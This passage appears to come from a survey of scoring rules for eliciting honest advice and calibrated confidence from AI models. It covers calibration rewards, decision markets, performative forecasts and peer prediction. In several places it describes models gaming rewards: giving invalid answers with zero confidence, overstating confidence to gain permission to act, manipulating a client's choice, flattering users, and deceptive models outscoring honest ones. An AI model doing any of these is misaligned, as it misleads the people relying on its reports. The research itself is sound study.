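Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with the logarithmic version, it almost always gave an invalid option with zero confidence. Those answers were always wrong, so the zero confidence was perfectly calibrated. With the Brier version, the model reached 34.4% accuracy. On ordinary factual questions, however, training with the logarithmic version lowered accuracy by only a few points.

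Tan and colleagues did find the failure on practical data. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions from which they had removed some of the source material. On the hardest group, accuracy was 21% with the simple 1-or-0 reward, 20% with correctness minus the Brier penalty, 10% with the double penalty, and 2% with the logarithmic version. Accuracy fell proportionally less on easy questions. On one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty and the logarithmic version both reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another the double penalty did no visible harm. Giving the logarithmic score about a fifth of the weight prevented the problem. A client would find a partial collapse hard to detect, because the model still answers easy questions well but no longer attempts the hard ones.

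### What calibration rewards achieve

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither, so the model had to detect when information was missing. They tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

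Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
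| Reward of 1 or 0, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's stated confidence varied across the whole range and tracked its success, so it was not just stating its average accuracy every time. The model trained on the simple reward stated between 90% and 100% confidence in nearly all its answers.

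Prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty improves its calibration much less than training it with a calibration reward. The prompt reduced the conventionally trained model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this applies to stated confidence too. If a model gives "95%" every time, it never produces a "60%" that training could reward, however good the scoring rule is.

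### Caution, reasoning and several answers at once

Some work from 2026 adjusts the reward to suit particular kinds of advice. The Brier penalty treats overstatement and understatement alike, but a client may prefer an advisor that errs towards caution. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An advisor that states 99% and is wrong gets −3.6, compared with −0.98 under Damani's formula. Stating one's true confidence still maximizes the expected reward, but small overstatements lower it more than small understatements do. Models trained on such rewards tended to be less overconfident. On one set of mathematics problems, though, accuracy on the easier questions was only 33%, against 53% with the simple reward.

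In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state its confidence in its reasoning and, separately, in its answer. When the answer is right, the reward penalizes a gap between the two. When it is wrong, the reward also penalizes confidence in the reasoning. In mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the calibration error to 0.18, from 0.22 with Damani's reward, and recovered most of the accuracy that Damani's reward had lost. Calibration rewards can lower accuracy more than they did in the original study. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Damani's reward cut mathematics accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%, while accuracy with Lee and Lee's reward was 56.7%.

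However, the additional terms make the reward improper. They add a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and a penalty for any gap between the two confidences when it is right. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence in its answer somewhat below the true chance that the answer is right. This bias may help offset a model's overconfidence, but a model that optimized the reward perfectly would be underconfident.

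A doctor diagnosing a patient, or a business owner wondering why sales have dropped, may need several possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three answers with a confidence for each. Its reward was the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty across all three. In one example, the model gives a patient a 40% chance of tuberculosis and 30% each of pneumonia and bronchitis. On a set of medical cases, the model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 from sampling a single-answer model three times, and used less than half as much text. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, its first answers were also better than the single-answer model's.

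Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when advice consists of choosing from a short fixed list. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a public legal office that assigns incoming court communications to the right unit. The model outputs a probability for every option, so developers who know the correct one can apply a proper scoring rule directly to those probabilities. This has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise of sampling answers. In a first trial on real documents, the model agreed with the office's existing AI classifier on 91% of them, though that classifier may not always be correct.

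### Unfamiliar questions and long answers

A planning assistant will see leases and ledgers unlike any in its training. Calibration rewards help with unfamiliar questions, but much less than with familiar ones. In Damani's study, the stated confidence of the model trained with these rewards still missed its actual success rate on unfamiliar questions by about 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. The conventionally trained model did far worse, and was right about 30% of the time when it claimed 80% to 90% confidence on unfamiliar questions.

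Good calibration on a new set of questions can be a coincidence. On one test of common sense, all the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, so the conventionally trained one looked well calibrated because it always gave confidence between 85% and 100%. A model can also have lower calibration error while its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Lee and Lee measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where random confidence would score 50%. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 54% after training with either their reward or Damani's. Training had brought its confidence closer to its average success rate, but that confidence was little help in deciding which answers to trust, much like that of the broker who tells every owner "60%". A newer model, Qwen3-8B, did better, at 69% with their reward and 66% with Damani's.

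These studies used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, and mostly questions with short answers that software can check. Written advice is harder to score. A memo on whether to expand a business might make ten separate claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Reporting 35% confidence in the whole memo would be accurate, but the owner would not know which claim to check. Training has a similar problem, because a single reward for the whole memo does not identify which claim was wrong.

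*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that adding a Brier penalty to the reward for long answers gives "weak and brittle learning signals", because calibration has to hold for each claim while the training method compares whole answers that make different claims. It instead trains the model on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidences, favouring the version whose confidences fit the facts better. Software can then remove low-confidence claims or show the client the confidences. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical reports, with one version of the reward for a whole report and another for each sentence.

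Without such training, a model's probabilities become a worse guide to its accuracy as an answer gets longer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured confidence by the average probability that models gave to their own words. The calibration error of this measure grew from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Correcting the probabilities afterwards, by grouping them and comparing each group with its actual success rate, kept the error much lower through most of the text. All these methods need someone to establish which claims were true, which is often impossible for advice.

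### When later training undoes the effect

A calibration reward trains a model to state its confidence accurately, but the scoring normally stops when training does, so the model has no continuing incentive to stay accurate. If the market then changes and the model's forecasts stop coming true, it keeps stating confidence as it learned to in training.

Further training can also erase the disposition. Deployers often fine-tune a model by training it a little more on examples from their own field. In experiments reported in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), this generally made stated confidence less accurate on a separate test of truthfulness. In one case, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier penalty by 14.7 points, and a gentler method raised it by 9.1. Yet *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that fine-tuning could restore calibration that reinforcement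 learning had damaged. The choice of examples may explain the difference, since the successful training included both the tested tasks and exercises in which the model judged its own answers.

Training on user approval is especially risky because users may reward answers that agree with them or sound confident. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes protecting calibration by subtracting the absolute gap between confidence and correctness from the reward. This is the improper linear score again. A model that is more likely right than wrong would get the highest expected reward by claiming 100% confidence, so the safeguard would encourage overconfidence. Squaring the gap would fix the incentive, though the developer would still need to know the right answers.

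A model's developer cannot be solely responsible for its calibration. An accounting-software firm that fine-tunes a well-calibrated model on its customers' ledgers may make it overconfident without noticing, and only testing the fine-tuned model would reveal the overconfidence.

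## When the advice decides what is done

The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption suits weather forecasting, because a forecast doesn't change whether it rains. A shop owner, however, uses forecasts to choose between plans, and only the chosen plan has an outcome to score. An advisor paid for accuracy therefore has a reason to care which plan the owner chooses.

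### How pay for accuracy can produce bad advice

Suppose the owner can afford only one of two plans. Plan A, expanding into the unit next door, has a 50% chance of success. Plan B, opening a café in the back room, has a 25% chance. Either plan would bring in $40,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The broker knows these chances and gives the owner a forecast for each plan. The owner tries the plan with the higher forecast, and the broker earns $100 times (1 − Brier penalty) for the forecast on that plan.

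If the broker reports honestly, the owner chooses A. The expected penalty is 0.25, so the broker earns $75 on average. If the broker says A has a 20% chance, the owner chooses B. The forecast for B is true, so the expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and the broker earns $81.25 on average. The lie earns the broker an extra $6.25 and costs the owner $10,000 on average. Nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries A, and the broker's forecasts for the plans that owners do try are perfectly calibrated.

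The lie lowers the broker's expected penalty because the Brier penalty is smaller for events that are nearly certain, including nearly certain failures. If a third plan were sure to fail, the broker could give it a 1% chance and the others 0%, and expect a penalty of 0.0001. The logarithmic score has the same weakness. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces the logarithmic version of the two-plan example to the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm.

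In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment formula can fully solve the problem if the client's decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same report always leads to the same choice. For example, one broker might believe that the chances are 50% and 25%, and another that they are 50% and 10%. Either honest report leads the owner to choose A. The pay for a given report can then depend only on how A turns out, and because the brokers agree about A, they expect the same pay from that report. At least one of them can therefore give the other's report without lowering their own expected pay.

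A client can settle for a broker who identifies the best plan and is honest only about that plan. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a formula by Othman and Sandholm that achieves this when there are two outcomes. A broker who gives the chosen plan a probability *r* receives 2*r* − *r*² if it succeeds and loses *r*² if it fails. Damani and colleagues use the same formula, correctness minus the Brier penalty, as a training reward. A broker who honestly reports a probability *p* expects to receive *p*², which is 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B, and so wants the owner to choose A. The broker can report any figure below 50% for B without harming the owner, who still chooses A.

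The formula works because it rewards success as well as accuracy. Othman and Sandholm also showed that no formula that treats all outcomes alike can achieve even this weaker goal. Somebody therefore has to specify how good each outcome is before the advisor reports. That is easy for a café and much harder for a medical treatment that prolongs life but causes pain.

### Decision markets

The same difficulty arises when many people forecast together. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast what would happen under each option and the client uses those forecasts to help choose. Each trader earns the amount by which their forecast improves on the previous one, and the organizer cancels all bets on the options the client rejects.

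*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a trader in a prediction market profits by misleading the company that relies on it. The company must invest in solar or wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader collects the reward for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

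Othman and Sandholm's formula does not stop traders in a market from profiting by false reports. Chen and Kash recount an example in which the market gives two options 80% and 30%, while a trader believes that the second figure should be 75%. The trader earns nothing by reporting 75%, because the client still chooses the first option, but makes a profit by reporting 81%, which switches the choice to the second. Later traders with the same beliefs gain nothing by correcting the false figure, so it can persist.

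### Giving every option a chance

Chen and Kash proved that strict incentives for honesty are possible if the client gives every option some chance of being the one tried. In the version that Chen and colleagues later set out, the client chooses each option *a* with a probability *R*(*a*) above zero, and divides the advisor's score by that probability:

payment = score for the forecast of *a* ÷ *R*(*a*).

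When the advisor works out the average payment, each option's score is multiplied by *R*(*a*), the chance that the client tries it, and divided by the same number, so the two cancel. The average payment is therefore the sum of the expected scores for all the options, as if the client had tried every one, and steering the client does not change it. Chen and colleagues compare the client to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be chosen, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

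Suppose the shop owner chooses the plan with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. An honest broker expects a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. If the broker instead says 20% for A, the expected penalty on A rises to 0.34 and the total to 0.5275. The owner would then try A only one time in ten, but the penalty would be ten times as large when that happened.

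The drawback is that the owner sometimes knowingly takes the worse plan. Doing this one time in ten costs the owner an average of $1,000 per decision. Doing it one time in a hundred reduces the cost to $100, but the penalty on those occasions is 100 times the ordinary one. A broker who honestly gave the café a 25% chance and then saw it succeed would be penalized $5,625, compared with $56.25 under ordinary scoring.

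Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market must give even bad options some chance of being chosen, and that relying on a single advisor avoids this only in rare cases. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Training an AI model this way would also require very large amounts of data if those probabilities were very small.

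Some advisors may never discover that they could score higher by lying. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated simple learning programs that advised a client on which of two urns to pick. When the client picked the less promising urn 10% of the time and weighted the scores accordingly, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When the client always picked the more promising urn, most programs that advised alone still learned to report accurately, even though a lie would have scored higher. Others learned to understate the chances of the urn they had no information about. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that such lies are hard to learn by small adjustments, because a lie too small to change the client's choice doesn't improve the score. Language models also learn by small adjustments, but unlike these programs,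 they can reason about their situation.

### An advisor who wants a particular decision

The broker in these examples cares about the decision only because it affects the score. Advisors often have other interests, such as a commission. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a hired banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it. Rain does not depend on the mayor's choice, so the mayor can always score the forecast, and only the kickback gives the forecaster a reason to misreport.

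Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the chance of rain is 40% or more, the forecaster believes it is 30%, and the kickback is $10. Under the $100 Brier payment, reporting 40% lowers the forecaster's average pay by $1 but earns the $10 kickback. Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*, a payment designed to add up to a proper score when combined with the advisor's private benefit. Here the mayor would subtract $10 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony is held in the hall, so the forecaster would gain nothing by exaggerating.

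The mayor must know the size of the kickback. If the mayor subtracts only $6, hiring the hall is still worth $4 to the forecaster. The forecaster will then exaggerate whenever the true belief is within 20 points of the threshold, because misreporting by 20 points lowers the expected payment by 100 × 0.2² = $4. Paying ten times as much for accuracy would shrink that range to about six points. Boutilier proves general bounds on how far an advisor will misreport and how much the client can lose. The client can also save money by making the score steeper only near the thresholds where the decision changes.

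### A share in the client's gain

Giving the broker part of the profit is a simpler way to align the broker's interests with the shop owner's. With a 5% share, the broker gets $2,000 if the chosen plan succeeds. Plan A is then worth $1,000 to the broker and plan B $500, so the broker recommends A. But the share is a weak incentive to work. The broker recovers $800 spent on reading the books only if the reading raises the owner's expected gain by at least $16,000. The share also gives the broker no reason to state a probability accurately.

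Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* how to obtain both a recommendation and a forecast by selling the advisor shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays 1% of the owner's gain, which comes to $400 if the plan succeeds. The first share costs $5, the second $15, the third $25, and so on. A broker who recommends A expects each share to pay $200 and buys 20 of them, from which the owner can infer that the chance of success is about 50%. The broker's expected profit is $2,000. If the broker recommended B instead, he would buy ten shares and expect a profit of only $500. Othman and Sandholm's formula works the same way. Stating a probability *r* is equivalent to buying 2*r* shares, each worth 1 if the plan succeeds, for a total price of *r*².

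Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some special cases, every payment rule that gives the advisor no reason to recommend a worse option is a sale of shares of this kind. They also prove that such a rule can give strict incentives for honesty about only one feature of the recommended plan's results, the client's expected gain. If the client also pays for accuracy about other features, the advisor will prefer plans whose results are easy to predict. Under a Brier-type score, for example, an honest forecast earns 0.2 on average for a plan with five equally likely outcomes, and 1 for a plan with one certain outcome, even a terrible one. So an owner who wants to know the chance of losing the family home, as well as the average profit, can't pay the same broker for an accurate estimate of that chance without risking a worse recommendation.

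Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that a client with several advisors shouldn't let any of them bet on the project failing, since that advisor would profit from a bad recommendation. Hudson adds that the client must be able to express every outcome as a gain or loss, and that giving an advisor a share of it can backfire if the advice changes what the client values or how honestly the client reports the result.

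### Two advisors scored against each other

Hudson's alternative is to consult two advisors and reward each with its own score minus the other's, making the rewards zero-sum. An easy plan raises both scores equally, so neither advisor benefits from steering the owner towards it.

Suppose two brokers know that the chances are 50% for plan A and 25% for plan B, and the owner goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan. If both understate A at 20%, the owner chooses B and both brokers earn zero. But either of them could say 50%, which would lead the owner to choose A and give that broker a penalty 0.09 lower than the other's. If both instead exaggerate B's chances at 60%, either can switch to the true 25% without changing the owner's choice and win by 0.1225. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no advisor can gain by changing their report alone, the client takes the best option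 and both advisors are honest about that option. The client does not have to choose at random or put a value on every outcome in the payment formula.

The proof assumes that both advisors know the true probabilities. If one broker knew more than the other about plan B, that broker would expect to win on B and would again have a reason to steer the owner towards it. Two copies of the same AI model, given the same documents, come much closer to this assumption than two human brokers do. A second copy can therefore remove the reward for lying, even though it shares the first one's faults. In Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated setting, models trained in this way did not learn to manipulate the client. The training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than just taking away the incentive did.

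Even honest probabilities can mislead if the advisor chooses the wrong outcomes to report. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a firm that must decide whether to replace its software. The firm values the possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| Outcome | Value | Keep old software | Install new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
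| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software has the higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45. If an advisor truthfully reported only that the old software has a 70% chance of meeting the target and the new one a 75% chance, a firm that assumed minor and major failures were equally likely would install the new software.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single advisor report the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision. Sometimes the crudest summary is enough, so the rule must give that summary the top score, but then the advisor can give the same summary every time. Their solution is to have one advisor propose a way of grouping the outcomes and let a second split the groups further. Both have an incentive to keep the grouping simple, but if a split changes the client's decision, the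 second advisor takes a bonus from the first. In equilibrium, the first advisor leaves out nothing that would change the decision, and the second has nothing to add. In another version, the first advisor may reply with further details that change the decision back. The researchers tested the idea with language models that selected a few tests to help a weaker model judge which of two pieces of code was better.

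### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome without anyone choosing between plans. Suppose the broker publishes a forecast of the shop's chance of surviving the year, and suppliers read it. If the forecast is 0%, suppliers stop giving credit and the shop has a 20% chance of survival. Each additional ten points in the forecast raises the real chance by five points. Only a forecast of 40% matches the shop's chance of survival after publication. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point*.

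Under the Brier score, the broker does best by publishing 0%, even though that forecast is false and halves the shop's chance of survival from 40% to 20%. The expected penalty is 0.20 for publishing 0% and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for publishing 40%, which would be accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest in such cases. For a yes-or-no event, if the forecast has only limited influence, they can design scores whose best forecast is arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation of yes-or-no events. He constructs a simple class of scores that deters it in a model where the client can audit the advisor.

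Whether a model learns to exploit its influence also depends on how the developer trains it. If the developer repeatedly collects outcomes and trains the model to match them, treating each batch as given, the shop forecast would move from 0% to 20%, then 30%, then 35%, and settle at 40%. A model trained this way never learns to exploit its influence, but Hudson lists ways the problem could still arise. A model might compare possible forecasts by the score each would earn, or competition might favour advisors whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. A model trained only on past events, which it could not affect, might also behave differently once it knows it can influence the outcome.

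### When a confident report earns permission

Some AI systems state how confident they are before they act, and a person or program uses that figure to decide whether to let them proceed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an advisor that is scored on the accuracy of its report and also rewarded if the report leads to permission. Suppose a shop owner is deciding whether to let an AI bookkeeping assistant pay an invoice. A correct payment saves the owner $200, a wrong one costs $300, and refusing permission costs nothing. The owner gains on average by giving permission if the chance of a correct payment is above 300/500, or 60%.

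Suppose also that the assistant's training rewarded it by the Brier score, plus a bonus worth 0.04 on the same scale for getting permission. If the owner approves every report of 60% or more, an assistant that believes the chance is 45% will say 60%, because the exaggeration worsens its expected score by 0.15² = 0.0225, which is less than the bonus. The penalty doesn't reach 0.04 until the exaggeration is 20 percentage points, so the owner will end up approving every payment with a chance above 40%. Payments near that figure lose about $100 each on average.

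The owner can correct for this by raising the bar until an assistant with a belief of exactly 60% would pay 0.04 to reach it:

(bar − 0.6)² = 0.04, so bar = 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8.

An assistant that is 59% confident would now lose 0.0441 by claiming 80%, so it reports honestly and the owner refuses permission. One that is 65% confident loses only 0.0225, so it claims 80% and gets permission. With the bar at 80%, the owner therefore approves exactly the payments that are worth making. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar set this way works for any strictly proper score, and that its position does not depend on how common good and bad invoices are. A gradual rule can also work if it is steep enough. In this example, the owner could let the chance of approval rise evenly from zero at a report of 70% to certainty at 80%.

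The decisions are right, but the reports are not calibrated. A report of 80% can reflect any belief from 60% to 80%, so the owner should not use it for anything else, such as deciding how much money to set aside for errors. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the client cannot avoid this by choosing a better approval rule, because any rule that sorts the cases perfectly also rewards exaggeration. Their method also fails if permission is worth too much to the assistant. Reports cannot exceed 100%, so in this example an assistant with a belief of 60% can lose at most 0.4² = 0.16 by exaggerating. If permission is worth more than that, no bar keeps out all the bad payments.

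A companion paper, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), calculates how much an advisor will overstate its confidence when higher confidence makes approval steadily more likely. Under the Brier score, the exaggeration is half the ratio of the weight on approval to the weight on accuracy, so if approval has one fifth the weight of accuracy, stated confidence rises by ten percentage points. An experiment with a language model covered 540 configurations and confirmed all five of the paper's hypotheses, and the researchers repeated it with two other model families. The experiment tested what happens when software picks the highest-scoring of several responses, which is only a rough guide to what training would do. One remedy the paper proposes is to separate the roles, so that the system stating the confidence does not gain from approval.

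### What changes with a deployed chatbot

A chatbot's advice is normally scored only during training, so these payment rules can affect it only then, with the developer in the client's place. The developer can sometimes avoid the problem entirely by testing every option. If the question is which of two changes will repair a program, software can try both and score both forecasts, whereas few business owners can try two expansions.

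The approval bar depends on further assumptions that rarely hold for a chatbot's clients. The client must have a known break-even probability and commit to the bar in advance, but a chatbot serves many clients whose break-even probabilities differ. The calculation also assumes that someone scores the report even when the client refuses permission. An accountant can check whether an unpaid invoice was genuine, but not whether an expansion that never took place would have succeeded.

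Both the bar and Boutilier's compensation rule require the client to know how strongly the advisor favours a particular decision. A human broker's commission is stated in a contract. But a model trained on user approval may favour encouraging answers, and even its developer may not know how much accuracy it would give up for them. Outsiders know even less because they cannot see the rewards used in training.

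Selling shares would at least give a stake to someone who can hold one. The accounting-software firm could charge the owner a percentage of the gain from the plan its assistant recommends, which it could measure from the shop's ledgers because it already has access to them. The firm would then want the model's recommendations to be good. It could train the model on the results of earlier plans, but it would have results only for the plans that owners had chosen.

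## Advice whose outcome cannot be checked

The payment rules described so far need an outcome to score, at least for the option the client tried. Much advice has no such outcome, or has one that comes too late. A retirement plan takes thirty years to succeed or fail, and by then a human adviser will have retired and an AI developer will have replaced its model many times. Someone who chose accountancy over nursing never learns how nursing would have gone. Advice about a contract clause is correct if a court would agree with it, but few clauses reach a court, so the advice can usually be checked only against the opinion of other lawyers.

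### Scoring one advisor against another

A client who consults several advisors separately can compare their reports. Rewarding the advisors for agreeing, the obvious method, penalizes unusual findings.

Suppose one shop lease in five contains a trap, such as a clause that lets the landlord end the lease early. A lawyer who reads such a lease finds the trap 60% of the time, and mistakenly finds one in 10% of sound leases. The shop owner asks two lawyers, who do not consult each other. A lawyer who finds a trap believes there is a 40% chance that the other will report one, while a lawyer who finds nothing puts that chance at 15%. If the owner paid each lawyer $100 when their answers matched, a lawyer who had found a trap would expect $40 for reporting it and $60 for calling the lease sound.

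Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better method, *peer prediction*, in 2005. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, explain, it scores the belief that a report implies about another person's report. The owner treats "trap" as a forecast that the other lawyer has a 40% chance of reporting a trap, and "sound" as a forecast of 15%. The owner then pays $100 times (1 − Brier penalty), using the other lawyer's report as the outcome. If the other lawyer is honest, the average payments are:

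| | Reports "trap" | Reports "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Found a trap | $76.00 | $69.75 |
| Found nothing | $81.00 | $87.25 |

Honesty earns $6.25 more in both cases, and nobody has to establish what the clause really means.

However, honesty is only one of the equilibria. If the other lawyer says "sound" every time, a lawyer's best reply is to do the same, which earns $97.75. Two honest lawyers average $85 each and also have to read the lease. The owner also has to know how common traps are and how often lawyers find them, or the implied forecasts will be wrong.

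### Answers more common than predicted

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* of 2004 removes the need for that knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The answer then earns

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate logarithmic score rewards accurate predictions.

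Suppose a large group of lawyers reads a lease that contains a trap, and 60% of them report it. Those who found the trap predicted that 40% of the group would report one, and the rest predicted 15%, so the geometric mean of all the predictions is 27%. The answer "trap" is more than twice as common as predicted and scores 0.80. The answer "sound" is given by 40%, against a predicted 69%, and scores −0.54. If the lease had been sound, "trap" would have scored −0.50 and "sound" 0.09. A lawyer who has found a trap thinks it 60% likely to be real, so she expects to score 0.28 if she reports it and −0.29 if she calls the lease sound. A lawyer who has found nothing expects to score 0.03 for "sound" and −0.37 for "trap".

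This works because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. Each lawyer therefore expects the group to underestimate how common that lawyer's own finding is.

The guarantee of honesty holds only for large groups, and lawyers could still agree to say "sound" without reading. But they have less reason to do so than under the original peer prediction. If everyone says "sound" and predicts that everyone will, each answer scores zero, while honest answers in this example score about 0.08 on average. Mytsyk and colleagues prove more generally that a group cannot raise its answer scores above the honest level by agreeing in advance on a rule that treats all its members alike.

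Later designs compare reports across several cases. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a score of this kind. Suppose two honest lawyers read the same 100 leases. On average, both report a trap in 8 and both say "sound" in 68, and each reports a trap that the other misses in 12. The score multiplies the two kinds of agreement and subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement:

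8 × 68 − 12 × 12 = 400.

A lawyer who always says "sound" earns zero, and one who answers by tossing a coin earns zero on average. The full payment is the product of the results from two separate batches of leases, so it is never negative on average.

But the score does not depend on what the advisors agree about. If half the leases were longer than twenty pages and both lawyers said "trap" for exactly those, they would score 50 × 50 = 2,500. The proof that honesty is best rules out this strategy by assuming that advisors have only their honest judgements to report.

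### Training language models against one another

These methods suit language models in some ways, because a developer can question many models cheaply, keep them from communicating with each other, and use the scores as training rewards.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a small "expert" model predicts one model's answer, first without and then with a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the log probability that the expert gives to the first model's answer. Informative answers should score highest, since someone who understands a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

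Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by the peer score. The second round restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the expert making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Rankings based on direct ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, judges did worse than chance at recognizing deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself, so its predictions depend heavily on whether the other answer is honest.

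The method was least reliable in the kinds of subject where clients most often have no outcome to check. The correlation between average peer score and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four models, deceptive models also outscored honest ones once they made up half the group, though this was less of a problem with a smaller expert.

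Chen, Zhu and colleagues leave the models' parameters unchanged. Several different models judge whether an answer is correct, and the multi-case score adjusts how each votes. The majority verdict then guides the model that produced the answer. This method improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion.

Mytsyk and colleagues apply the truth serum to a single model. They prompt it with a true-or-false question and a user pressing for one side, then sample a group of answers, each with a prediction of how the rest of the group will answer. Training on the resulting score made the model less likely to change its answer under pressure (4% of the time, down from 23%) and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The reward elicits what the model already tends to believe, so it can reduce flattery but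 cannot add knowledge the model lacks.

The theory may not explain this success. A simpler score that gives extra reward for rare answers, without asking for predictions, worked as well. A version of the truth serum designed for small groups did not reduce flattery, even though honesty is an equilibrium under it. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers reduces flattery.

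### Errors that models share

The main objection to peer scoring is that models trained on similar data make the same mistakes. They can agree on a wrong answer without coordinating, and a peer score will reward them for it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them, so using better models may not make errors less similar.

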